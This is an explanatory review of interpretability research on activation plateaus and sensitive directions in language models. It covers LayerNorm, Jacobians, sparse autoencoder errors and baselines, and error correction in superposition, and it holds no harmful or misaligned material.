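LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, and γ and β are learned vectors that scale and shift each coordinate. Only the division by σ is nonlinear, because σ depends on the activation.

To test whether plateaus need this step, Shinkle and Heimersheim used a version of GPT-2 Large without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) had made that version in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by replacing σ with a fixed number, its average at the moment of removal. Replacing σ everywhere at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they changed one normalization step at a time and trained the model a little further before moving to the next, for 600 training steps in total.

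The resulting model predicts web text almost as well as a control model that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of extra training. Its average loss was 2.638, compared with 2.624 for the control, so it gave the correct next token about 1.4 per cent less probability (as a geometric mean). On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.750 and 2.623, so the probability was about 12 per cent lower.

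This model's interpolation curves were almost identical to those of ordinary GPT-2 Large, though its plateaus were slightly less sharp. A network can thus have plateaus without dividing by σ. Shinkle and Heimersheim suspect that the removal disrupted the model and that further training might restore the sharpness.

LayerNorm may still contribute to plateaus in models that have it. Shinkle and Heimersheim noticed that activations became shorter around the boundary. Since LayerNorm rescales vectors to a standard length, a perpendicular step of a given size has a larger effect on a short vector than on a long one. For example, a step of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by 5.7°, but one of length 5 by 11.3°. This would make an ordinary model more sensitive at the boundary even if the MLPs did nothing unusual there.

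The altered model learned its plateaus while it still had LayerNorm, and 600 steps of further training may have preserved them by shifting LayerNorm's role to other parts of the model. Baroni and colleagues added a term to the training objective that encouraged activations at different token positions to have similar standard deviations, so the model learned to provide some of the regularity that LayerNorm normally enforces. They caution that the internals of their models are similar to those of the originals but not identical. Training a model without LayerNorm from the start would better test whether plateaus develop without it.

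### Where the MLPs react most

If the MLPs create the boundary, they should react more strongly to small changes there. Shinkle and Heimersheim first checked where the downstream activations actually move by measuring the step size, the L2 distance between activations at successive interpolation steps. The relative distance alone can't show this, because very different activations can have the same relative distance. Step sizes peaked sharply at the boundary, so the jump in relative distance reflects a real, rapid change in the activations.

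They then computed the Jacobian of each MLP, from its input to its output, at every step of the path. They summarized each matrix by its Frobenius norm:

‖J‖_F = √Σ Jᵢⱼ²

The norm spiked where the step size peaked. This happened consistently across layers, which supports the assumption that the steep parts line up.

The spikes were wide in early layers and narrow in deep ones. As in the example with ten layers, the steps start out evenly spaced, but each layer pulls most of them towards one of the two ends. Only a few steps are still near the boundary when they reach a deep layer, so the spike there would be narrower even if the deep MLP's sensitive region were just as wide as an early one's.

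The Frobenius norm has a simple interpretation, derived by Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. Let δ be a tiny random change whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance ε. The expected squared change in the output is approximately

E‖Jδ‖² = Σ Jᵢⱼ² E[δⱼ²] = ε ‖J‖_F²

The norm of the Jacobian J describes sensitivity averaged over all directions. An interpolation moves in only one direction u at each point, so the relevant quantity is ‖Ju‖. An MLP might react strongly to a direction the path never takes, which would raise the norm without changing the output along the path. Shinkle and Heimersheim mention this limitation and suggest multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of the step.

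Another difficulty is that a layer adds the MLP's output to the residual stream instead of replacing the stream with it. Leaving attention and normalization aside, a small change δ in the stream becomes approximately δ + Jδ, where J is the MLP's Jacobian. The layer stretches distances by a factor of 1.5 if J multiplies every vector by 0.5, and halves them if J multiplies every vector by −0.5. J has the same Frobenius norm in both cases, although the first sharpens a boundary and the second flattens a plateau. An MLP with a norm near zero does neither, because the change passes through nearly intact.

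The Jacobian norms therefore fit the proposed mechanism but do not fully establish it. In particular, they do not show how much of the flat stretch comes from layers that compress distances on the plateau. If the layers only enlarged distances at the boundary, the two ends would move far apart, and every other change would be small as a share of the total, so the relative distance would show a plateau even though nothing had suppressed small changes. Measuring the directional response of whole layers would help to distinguish compression on the plateau from expansion at the boundary.

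Counting the neurons that switch on or off adds some detail about what changes inside the MLPs. For an MLP with ReLU, the Jacobian is

J = W₂ D W₁

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Jacobian can change only when a neuron switches. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so its Jacobian also changes between switches, and counting positive outputs gives only an approximation.

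Shinkle and Heimersheim corrected for the distance moved and still found a higher density of switches at the boundary, where steps are longer. This suggests that many neurons take part in the change. It doesn't explain the height of the Jacobian spike, however, because switching a neuron on adds a term to the Jacobian and switching one off removes a term.

### Earlier findings in image classifiers

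Researchers saw similar patterns in image classifiers before anyone wrote about activation plateaus in language models. Novak and colleagues trained fully connected networks, which have neither attention nor convolution, to recognize handwritten digits. They then measured the networks' sensitivity along an ellipse in image space that passed through three training images of different digits. Sensitivity dropped sharply near the training images. Along random ellipses, which almost certainly came nowhere near a real image, it stayed roughly constant.

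Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity by the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities. This measure includes the softmax, which can make a confident prediction look insensitive for the same reason that it prolongs the flat part of a KL curve. But the team also counted how often neurons switched along the ellipse. This count doesn't depend on the softmax, and it too fell near the training images.

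The closest precedent for the layer-by-layer findings is the work of Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*. A decision boundary separates inputs that a classifier assigns to different classes. For the map from the image to a hidden layer, with Jacobian J, they computed the magnification factor √det(JᵀJ), which measures how much the map enlarges a small volume of input space. (When the layer has fewer dimensions than the image, they used only the nonzero eigenvalues of JᵀJ.)

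Before training, the magnification factor in a small digit classifier varied without clear structure along a path between two images. After training, it was largest near the middle of the path, roughly where the predicted digit changed, and small near the two images. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-34, a much deeper image classifier. The contrast between the boundary and the ends of the path was weakest after the first of the network's four blocks of layers and strongest after the last. The network also magnified areas near incorrect decision boundaries, but not the area between three correctly classified images of one class. The work was later published in workshop proceedings as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2026).

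The growing contrast with depth resembles what Shinkle and Heimersheim saw in GPT-2 Large, but their Jacobians measured each MLP separately. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used Jacobians that combine the effect of all layers up to a given point. The magnification factor also combines many directions into one number, so, like the Frobenius norm, it can't show how sensitivity differs between directions. Both studies of classifiers moved through mixtures of images, most of which don't resemble any real image.

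Shinkle and Heimersheim take the resemblance as a hint that plateau boundaries in language models may separate related categories of meaning. This is easy to check in a classifier because its training labels define the categories. It is harder to check in a language model, which learns to predict the next token without labels that define which meanings a boundary should separate.

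## Sensitive directions and the choice of baseline

Pushing a model's activations in almost any direction will change the output if the push is large enough. A direction is therefore "sensitive" only relative to a baseline, meaning that a smaller push changes the output along that direction than along the baseline directions. The early results on sensitive directions turned out to depend heavily on which baseline the researchers chose.

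### Two comparisons with random vectors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a surprisingly large effect on a model's output. An SAE never reproduces an activation x exactly, so its reconstruction SAE(x) lies at some distance ε from x. Gurnee replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-2 small with their reconstructions and, as a control, with random points at the same distance ε. The random displacements were isotropic, meaning that every direction in the 768-dimensional space was equally likely. Over about 2 million tokens of web text, the reconstructions caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did, depending on the layer.

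Gurnee ruled out two simple causes of the gap between SAE reconstructions and random points. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but shortening the original activation to the same length had almost no effect on the output. Errors compounding across token positions could not explain the gap either, because it remained more than twofold when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. The gap varied a lot between tokens. Gurnee compared the reconstruction for each token tested with 500 random points, and found that some reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point while others were far worse.

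Gurnee called the errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) recall in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that the finding puzzled interpretability researchers. The SAE had been trained to produce outputs close to x, but those outputs seemed to harm the model's predictions unusually badly.

Jack Lindsey described a more encouraging experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of preliminary notes from the company's interpretability team. Lindsey trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each latent, he took texts on which it was active and either set its value to zero or doubled it. He then measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text, and compared this with the damage from other perturbations of the same length. Perturbations along the latents' directions did more damage than chance would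 suggest, and Lindsey concluded that these directions are effective for changing the model's output.

Giglemiani and colleagues note in their summary of the experiment that ablating a latent also disturbed the model much more than doubling it. If a latent has value f and direction d, ablation moves the activation x to x − fd and doubling moves it to x + fd. The two steps have the same length and lie on the same line, so the asymmetry must come from the sign. Removing something present in the activation appears to disturb the model more than adding the same amount again. This asymmetry became important later, when researchers examined their baselines more closely.

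### Why isotropic vectors are a weak control

Both Gurnee and Lindsey suspected that isotropic vectors were too weak a baseline, since much of their length may lie in dimensions that real activations hardly use. An SAE's error should have less of its length in those dimensions, because the SAE was trained on real activations.

A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that each axis i has its own curvature hᵢ, so that for small perturbations

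KL ≈ ½ Σ hᵢ δᵢ²

and that real activations have variance σᵢ² along it. For random displacements of length ε, the expected KL divergence is then roughly

isotropic: (ε²/2) · (average of hᵢ)

covariance-matched: (ε²/2) · Σ σᵢ²hᵢ / Σ σᵢ²

The isotropic vector gives every axis equal weight, while the covariance-matched vector weights each axis by how much real activations vary along it. In the invented example from the discussion of plateaus, activations have a standard deviation of 10 along ten axes and 1 along the other 758. If the curvature is 1 along the ten and 0.1 along the rest, the average curvature is 0.11 for the isotropic vector and 0.61 for the covariance-matched vector. The covariance-matched vector therefore has more than five times the effect of an isotropic vector of the same length. This gap is larger than the one Gurnee found, even though neither vector has a meaningful direction.

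### Pushing towards another real activation

Heimersheim and Mendel designed their July 2024 test of sensitive directions with this problem in mind. They pushed a real activation towards either another real activation or a covariance-matched random point. They expected the difference between two real activations to consist of a couple of hundred features, about half of them with a negative sign, and a random direction to spread the same length over many more features.

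The plateau ended sooner in directions towards real activations, for both straight pushes and rotations. Its length was measured as the angle at which the KL divergence first exceeded 0.5. This angle separated the two groups of directions reasonably well, though the histograms overlapped more than expected from the individual curves.

They also asked whether one could find such directions by searching for the most sensitive ones. They blended one real and two random target points in varying proportions and measured the threshold angle in the direction of each blend. The pure real target, at one corner of the resulting triangular map, appeared to be a local optimum, because mixing in some of either random target made the plateau longer.

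This is weak evidence that the real direction is special. The map covers only two ways of changing a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Heimersheim and Mendel expected the optimum to disappear along other changes, because a blend concentrated on one of the many features should be even more sensitive. The map also has a simpler explanation. If real targets generally give shorter plateaus than random ones, mixing in a random target will usually lengthen the plateau, whether or not the exact direction matters.

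### Taking the base activation out of the direction

Two months later, Lee and Heimersheim identified the flaw that reduced Heimersheim's confidence in the result. The direction from a to a target t is t − a, which contains the original activation with a minus sign. If D is the distance between them, a push of length α gives

a + α(t − a)/D = (1 − α/D) a + (α/D) t

Moving halfway from the original activation a to the target t removes half of a. The push therefore weakens everything the model had represented about the text and also adds something new. If a and t are perpendicular and equally long after the average activation is subtracted from each, removing what was distinctive about a accounts for half of the squared length of t − a. An SAE direction doesn't generally include such a removal, so comparing it with t − a would be unfair in the opposite way from comparing it with an isotropic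 vector.

Lee and Heimersheim solved this by taking the difference of two points unrelated to a. They call the result a mixture. In the table, x₁ and x₂ are activations from other texts, and r₁ and r₂ are random points with the mean and covariance of real activations.

| Name | Direction | Subtracts the base activation? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | equal variance in all dimensions | no |
| Cov-random difference | r₁ − a | yes |
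| Cov-random mixture | r₁ − r₂ | no |
| Real difference | x₁ − a | yes |
| Real mixture | x₁ − x₂ | no |

If the linear representation hypothesis holds, subtracting one activation from another, x₁ − x₂, cancels anything that all activations share and leaves only a combination of features. Some of these features have a negative sign, which may not correspond to anything the model uses. Still, the baseline is useful for testing whether a candidate direction affects the model more than an arbitrary mixture of the model's supposed features.

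Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2 small's activations in straight lines at the input to its seventh layer (layer 6 counting from zero). They perturbed every token position in 16,000 passages of 128 tokens and averaged the KL divergence over all 2 million tokens. The pushes reached a length of 101, somewhat more than the average distance of 82 between two real activations at that layer. Repeating the baseline comparison on 15 million tokens gave the same results.

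Both kinds of difference changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures, which fits Lindsey's finding about ablation. Cov-random mixtures had more effect than isotropic vectors. As in the earlier experiment, the real difference had more effect than the cov-random difference. But real and cov-random mixtures, whose directions don't include the base activation, had nearly the same effect. Lee and Heimersheim conclude that subtracting the base activation had probably influenced the original finding.

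The subtraction alone can't explain that finding, because both directions that Heimersheim and Mendel compared included it. The end point may matter as well. A push along x₁ − a ends at an activation that the model produces on real text, which probably has its own plateau, whereas a push along x₁ − x₂ generally doesn't end at such an activation. On this reading, the July 2024 experiment detected the boundary between two plateaus, much as the interpolation experiments do, and gave little evidence about whether the direction consisted of features.

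The results from rotations are also harder to dismiss than those from straight pushes. A rotation uses only the part of t − a that is perpendicular to a, which is identical to the perpendicular part of t. Subtracting a therefore makes no difference, and every rotation by a given angle removes the same share of the original activation. Heimersheim and Mendel still found that real targets produced earlier jumps, though their rotations were at a much earlier layer. Lee and Heimersheim's correction shows that the difference between two real activations is a poor stand-in for a feature, but it doesn't fully account for Heimersheim and Mendel's result.

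The correction also does not rule out special directions. A real mixture contains hundreds of features, and mixing that many might hide the effect of each one. Later experiments tested this possibility with purer directions.

### What became of the pathological errors

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment with the new baselines. They confirmed that SAE reconstructions change the output far more than isotropic points at the same distance. When they instead displaced the activation along a cov-random or real mixture, the average KL divergence was generally much closer to the reconstruction's. At the layer they studied most, the two divergences were nearly equal for SAEs with very different sparsity. The match was worse at some other layers, and they do not explain why.

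The SAE errors thus seemed pathological mostly because of the baseline they were compared with. Displacements with the same covariance as real activations do about as much harm. This is a mixed result for anyone who relies on SAEs, because changing the baseline doesn't reduce how much the reconstructions change the model's predictions.

A sparse autoencoder's error can have an ordinary effect without being random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90 per cent of its norm. Such structured errors might systematically remove parts of the original activation. If so, a mixture would be a slightly too gentle baseline, and the remaining gaps at some layers would be less surprising.

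### Sparser and end-to-end SAEs

An SAE's error reflects what the SAE misses. To test the directions the SAE does find, Lee and Heimersheim picked latents that were inactive in the given passage and pushed activations along those latents' directions. They compared SAEs with different values of L0, the average number of active latents an SAE uses to describe a token's activation.

Every set of latents had more effect than isotropic vectors, in line with Lindsey's result. Compared with cov-random mixtures, some sets had more effect and others had less, depending on the SAE. Latents from SAEs with a lower L0 consistently had more effect. One possible reason is that an SAE restricted to a few latents has to use each of them for a broad pattern that accounts for much of the variance. Its latents would then lie in directions in which activations vary a lot, and the model tends to react to those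 directions anyway. Sensitivity isn't a reliable test of SAE latents in general if changing one training setting moves them from below the baseline to above it.

End-to-end SAEs offered a sharper test because their training should favour directions that the model uses. An ordinary SAE is trained to reproduce the activation itself, while an end-to-end SAE is trained to produce a reconstruction that leaves the model's output unchanged, as measured by KL divergence. A second version, called e2e+ds (for "downstream"), is also trained to reproduce the activations in later layers, which discourages reconstructions that produce the right output through unusual computations in those layers.

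Lee and Heimersheim compared the three types of SAE at similar sparsity, with an L0 of 30.9 for the ordinary SAE, 27.5 for the end-to-end one and 31.4 for e2e+ds. The plain end-to-end latents had the least effect on the output. Ordinary latents also had more effect than e2e+ds latents for short pushes, though the difference shrank as the pushes grew longer. Lee and Heimersheim had expected the opposite. They suggest that end-to-end latents are spread more evenly over all directions, which would weaken their effect as it does for isotropic vectors. They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents.

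So an SAE trained explicitly on the output has less influential directions than one trained without regard to it. This makes it doubtful that average sensitivity identifies the directions a model uses, unless end-to-end training does not work as intended.

The errors of end-to-end SAEs behave differently from their latents. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the error of an ordinary SAE, the KL curve stayed close to that of a cov-random mixture. For an end-to-end SAE, the curve stayed low up to a length of about 50, then rose steeply. The initial low KL is unsurprising, since these SAEs learn to make large errors that hardly affect the output.

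### Activations assembled from latents

A latent might have little effect on its own but still be a building block of activations. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this by assembling artificial activations from the latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small. If an activation is just a "bag" of latents, a new selection of latents with realistic strengths should behave like a real activation.

A real activation at the input to the model's second layer has about 21 active latents. On average, the strongest accounts for roughly half of the total strength and the next for about a tenth. Giglemiani and colleagues kept the strengths from a real activation and replaced the latents in three ways. The first method chose the new latents at random. The second chose each new latent from the ten closest to the old one in how often they fire. The third also copied some of the geometry. It chose a new strongest latent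 at a realistic angle to the original strongest latent, then chose the others so that each had the same cosine similarity to the new strongest latent as the latent it replaced had to the original strongest latent.

In one experiment, they pushed real activations towards these artificial targets and recorded where the L2 distance after the last layer rose most steeply. They ran it once with steps of fixed length and once with steps of 1 per cent of the distance to the target. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, measures how much the results differ from those for real targets, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap).

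| Target of the push | Steepest step, fixed length | KS | Steepest step, % of distance | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| Random point, matched covariance | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 |
| Latents chosen at random | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
| Latents with matching frequency | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
| Matching frequency and cosines | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |

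With fixed steps, the most elaborate recipe gives results much closer to those for real targets than the other two do. Giglemiani and colleagues take this as evidence against the bag of latents, but most of the advantage disappears when the steps are a percentage of the distance to the target. The recipes' targets lie at different distances from the base activation, and a jump near the middle of a longer path takes more fixed steps to reach. Dividing the average length of the push at the jump by the average share of the path covered gives a rough distance of 39 for the elaborate recipe, 44 for matching frequencies and 46 for random latents, compared with 40 for real targets. Giglemiani and colleagues write that matching the frequencies still helps in the percentage version, but in their figures the results for random latents are slightly closer to those for real targets than the results for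 either matched set.

In the first two rows, real targets produce earlier jumps than random ones, even in L2 distance. This appears to restore the original claim about sensitive directions, but all of these directions are computed by subtracting the base activation, so the same objection applies to these results as to those of Heimersheim and Mendel.

The other experiment tested whether the artificial activations have plateaus of their own. Giglemiani and colleagues used them as starting points in the L2 threshold test in which real activations had outlasted covariance-matched random ones. Real activations outlasted the artificial ones too. Artificial activations with matching frequencies and cosines lasted about as long as random points, and those with matching frequencies alone did not last as long.

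Reconstructions of real activations, which use the latents that were actually active, also have plateaus, so the SAE's inaccuracy doesn't explain the result. As targets, they were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, with the steepest rise at step 41.5 instead of 41.1. Plateaus therefore seem to depend on which latents occur together. Copying each latent's angle to the strongest one doesn't capture this, because it ignores, for example, which latents tend to be active on the same texts.

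This result is stronger evidence against treating activations as arbitrary sums of latents than it is for the latents themselves. Any method that reproduces an activation accurately will preserve its plateau, whatever directions it uses. The experiment covers only one SAE at one layer of a small model, but it suggests that building an activation by adding and removing latents may produce a state that the model handles less robustly than a real one.

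### Contrastive directions against the stronger baseline

*Finding Features in Transformers* applied the improved baseline to Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. Its random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts, as in Lee and Heimersheim's real mixture. The researchers compared these with SAE latents and with contrastive directions computed from thirty matched prompts per class. The contrastive pairs were English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female. The researchers rotated the last token's activation in an early layer and measured L2 distance in the second-to-last layer.

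The contrastive directions left the plateau at much smaller angles than the random ones. SAE latents mostly behaved like random directions, whether they were active on the prompt, active on the opposite class, or drawn from anywhere in the dictionary. On Gemma, the contrast between English and Mandarin also held with straight pushes, with KL divergence and cosine distance as measures, and with a perturbation at layer 8 instead of layer 2.

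These results renew support for the idea of sensitive directions, using a better candidate for a feature and a fairer control, but the earlier problem may partly remain. The researchers pushed English prompts along the direction "Mandarin minus English", which removes something the prompt contains while adding something new. A difference between two unrelated web texts does this only by chance. If removal disturbs a model more than addition, as Lindsey's experiment suggests, part of the Mandarin direction's advantage could come from removing English. Pushing the same prompts along a contrast that doesn't apply to them, such as Python minus Haskell, would help separate the two effects.

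### Controls for a claim of sensitivity

A fair comparison starts with perturbations of equal length or angle. But length is a poor guide to importance. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary SAE training tends to neglect features with small activation values even when they strongly influence the output. Equal length removes one confounding factor, but a feature's natural size may be well below that of the test perturbation.

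The baseline directions should have the same covariance as real activations and remove as much of the base activation as the candidate direction does. If the candidate only adds something, the baseline should be a mixture, and if the candidate replaces one property with another, the baseline should also replace something that is present.

Results from different experiments are comparable only if the experiments perturb at the same layer and measure at the same layer. In GPT-2 small, two real activations are typically about 40 apart at the input to the second layer and about 82 apart at the input to the seventh, so a perturbation of length 20 covers about half of that distance at the second layer and about a quarter at the seventh.

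The choice of metric also matters, because KL divergence exaggerates the flat part of the curve. Averages can mislead too. If one token in ten reaches a KL divergence of 5 and the others stay at 0.05, the mean is 0.545, even though nine in ten predictions have hardly changed. Lee and Heimersheim relied mainly on means and acknowledge that the pattern was less clear in individual curves.

A threshold reduces each curve to a single point, and the ranking of directions can depend on which threshold is used. The errors of end-to-end SAEs look harmless at any threshold that the baseline reaches before a length of 50, but they rise steeply beyond that length, which could reverse the ranking at a higher threshold. Reporting several thresholds, or the whole distribution of curves, would reveal such a reversal.

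## Error correction as an explanation, and how it was tested

Comparing single directions can show that a model is more sensitive to some than to others, but not why it has plateaus. This line of research started with the idea that plateaus come from error correction, in which the model suppresses the small unwanted feature values that superposition produces.

### Why interference has to be removed

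Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out the argument for networks that consist only of MLP layers. In their model, each feature is either present or absent (fₖ is 1 or 0), and an activation a is the sum of the directions of the present features. A later layer reads feature k with a vector rₖ. The interference is at most ε if

|rₖ · a − fₖ| < ε

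for every feature and every input. With an interference of 0.1, an absent feature might read 0.1 instead of 0, and a present one 0.9 instead of 1.

Problems arise when the network computes with these readings, for example to detect which pairs of features occur together. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) can detect one pair, but 1,000 features form almost 500,000 pairs. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it fires when any two of them are present. The next layer detects a particular pair by averaging all the neurons connected to both features. This takes far fewer neurons because only a few features are present at a time, but the results are approximate.

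The errors then become part of the next layer's input. If each layer tripled them, an interference of 0.02 would grow to 0.54 in three layers, and the network could no longer distinguish present features from absent ones. Hänni and colleagues note that the error may grow exponentially when such layers are stacked without correction. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, write that the same accumulation limited an earlier construction to a single layer. They designed networks that eliminate the error and can therefore have any depth.

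A linear map can't clean up the readings, since it scales signal and error alike. A nonlinear function can, for example

g(z) = 2 ReLU(z − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.75)

An error-correcting circuit that turns any reading below 0.25 into 0 and any reading above 0.75 into 1 needs two neurons per feature. A network in superposition has more features than neurons, so Hänni and colleagues construct a correction layer that itself works in superposition. With d neurons, the layer handles up to roughly d^1.5 features and reduces interference by a large factor, but doesn't remove it completely. Their deep networks alternate between layers that compute and layers that correct, so half of the layers only reduce interference.

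The function g is flat, then steep, then flat again, like the interpolation curves of real models. For the later layers, a small perturbation is just more interference, so they should remove it too. The theory also puts the correction in the MLPs, where Shinkle and Heimersheim found the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. (It could hardly put it anywhere else, as its networks have no attention.)

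Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 small "weak evidence" for error correction. Their proofs apply to very large networks with binary features, only a few of which are present at once, and they chose the weights directly instead of training the networks. They acknowledge that their whole way of looking at network computation "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

Another of their results is that one can read whether any two features occur together from the activations of a wide MLP, even when its weights are random. Being able to read a concept from an activation is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. This is a reason to also perturb the activation, which tests whether the later layers react to the change.

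### A threshold in numbers

Suppose a model has 20,000 features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and 20 of them are present at strength 1. Two random directions typically overlap by 1/√4,096 = 1/64, so the 20 present features give each absent feature a reading of about √20/64 ≈ 0.07, with either sign. The largest of these nearly 20,000 readings is about four times that size, or 0.28. A threshold of 0.5 would remove this interference and keep the present features.

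A random perturbation of length 3, about two-thirds of the activation's own length, changes each reading by about 3/64 ≈ 0.05. Combined with the existing interference, this raises the typical false reading to √(0.07² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.08 and the largest to about 0.34, so no absent feature passes the threshold. A perturbation of the same length along one absent feature raises that feature's reading by 3, six times the threshold. A length of 0.5 in that direction would be enough to switch the feature on, whereas a random perturbation would need a length between 6 and 7 to switch on any absent feature.

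Heimersheim and Mendel explained their GPT-2 results in this way, using rough figures of 100 active features out of 20,000. A simple threshold would struggle with those figures. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, 100 equally strong features with random directions produce a typical interference of √(100/768) ≈ 0.36, so about one in twelve absent features would read above 0.5 even without a perturbation. Real feature directions need not be random, and their strengths vary, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but a real network would need something more elaborate than one fixed threshold.

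The threshold picture also predicts that, if each feature has its own threshold, a push divided evenly between two features must be 1.41 times as long as a push along just one before either feature switches on. This is because each feature receives only 1/√2 of the mixed push's length.

### Comparing directions with their mixtures

In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used this prediction to test for error correction. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, rotating the last token's activation at layer 2 and measuring the L2 distance in the second-to-last layer. They took base activations from 30 five-token web-text prompts and used the median response across the prompts.

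For a pair of directions, they first made both perpendicular to the base activation and to each other. They then rotated the activation towards the mixture

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

where φ runs from 0° (only the first direction) to 90° (only the second). For each mixture they recorded the plateau-breaking angle α, the smallest rotation at which the response exceeded a threshold. They set this threshold separately for each pair, at half of the largest response that both directions reached on their own. An earlier version used one threshold for all directions, but some never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately.

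They assume that the response depends on a weighted sum of powers. If fᵢ are the privileged directions, wᵢ their weights and v the perturbation, then

R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ |fᵢ · v|^p)

where F is some function of one number. If the two tested directions are the only ones that matter for their mixtures, the plateau breaks where

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

with α₁ and α₂ for the breaking angles of the two pure directions. In suitably scaled coordinates, this equation describes a superellipse. At p = 2 it is a circle, and as p increases it bulges towards a square. A square means that each direction has its own threshold and the other makes no difference.

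The equation divides by each direction's own breaking angle, so the exponent reflects only how a direction compares with mixtures containing it, and sensitivity alone doesn't make it high. This avoids much of the dispute about which random vectors make a fair baseline.

Suppose each of two directions breaks the plateau at 30°. For an even mixture, the equation simplifies to

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin 30°

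| Exponent p | Breaking angle of the even mixture |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0° |
| 2.4 | 32.0° |
| 3 | 34.1° |
| 4 | 36.5° |
| no upper limit (square) | 45.0° |

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim obtained p = 2.40 for a wealth direction and a gender direction. At this value, the even mixture needs about 2° more rotation than it would at p = 2, while fully separate thresholds would require 15° more. The effect is small but larger than the scatter around the fitted curve. The measured points deviated from the curve by 1.2 per cent on average, and the predicted bulge at p = 2.40 is 6 per cent.

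The individual curves are also much less clear-cut than the threshold example. At every angle, pushing along the wealth or gender direction had more effect than pushing along a random one for most of the 30 prompts, but the share was as low as 63 per cent at some angles.

### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

Error correction in superposition must favour more directions than the activation has dimensions, and a response with p = 2 can't do that. For example, suppose three equally weighted features lie in a plane, with their lines 60° apart. A unit push along one of them gives a sum of squared projections of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. A unit push halfway between two of them gives 0.75 + 0.75 + 0 = 1.5. The response is the same in every direction, so it doesn't favour the three feature directions.

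In general, the sum at p = 2 equals vᵀAv, where A = Σ wᵢ fᵢ fᵢᵀ. Even with fewer features than dimensions, p = 2 can't make every feature direction more sensitive than every other direction. If A's eigenvalues are all equal, every direction is equally sensitive, and if they differ, some mixtures of the strongest features are more sensitive than the weakest feature.

A high enough exponent removes this limit. With three features in the plane, p = 3 gives a sum of 1.25 along a feature and 1.30 halfway between two, so the mixtures are still slightly more sensitive. At p = 6 the sums are 1.03 and 0.84, so the features are more sensitive.

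Features interfere less with each other in high-dimensional spaces because most of them barely overlap. The next table applies the response formula to 20,000 equally weighted features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The last column shows how much longer a random push must be to have the same effect as a push along a feature.

| Exponent p | Sum along a feature | Sum along a random direction | Extra length needed |
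|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 10% |
| 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 24% |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.12 | 110% |

The feature's own contribution is 1 in each row, and the rest comes from the thousands of small overlaps. At p = 2 the feature has a slight advantage over a random direction, but the most sensitive mixture of features would reach a sum of about 10. At p = 3 the overlaps add very little. At p = 2.3 the interference is weaker than at p = 2, but the combined overlaps still contribute more than the feature itself. So if the true exponent for this imaginary model were 2.3, its error correction would be rather poor.

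### The measured exponents

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 contrastive directions: 14 for concepts such as gender, honesty and tense, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. They kept the 318 pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.1, because making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would change what they represent. The other candidates were the 33 most active latents of an SAE and directions from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large downstream effect.

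The test used three kinds of control direction. PCA directions are those in which activations on ordinary text vary most. Random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Each random-difference direction is the average of 30 differences between activations on unrelated texts, so it is constructed like a contrastive direction, but without the shared concept.

The last column is calculated from the median exponent and assumes that each pure direction breaks the plateau at 30°.

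| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval of the mean | Median p | Even mixture breaks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 31.5° |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 31.0° |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 30.9° |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 29.8° |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 30.1° |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 30.1° |

The contrastive directions differ most clearly from the controls, with an interval well above all three control intervals. The interval for SAE latents is also above the controls, but only slightly. The evidence for MELBO is weak because its interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps all three control intervals.

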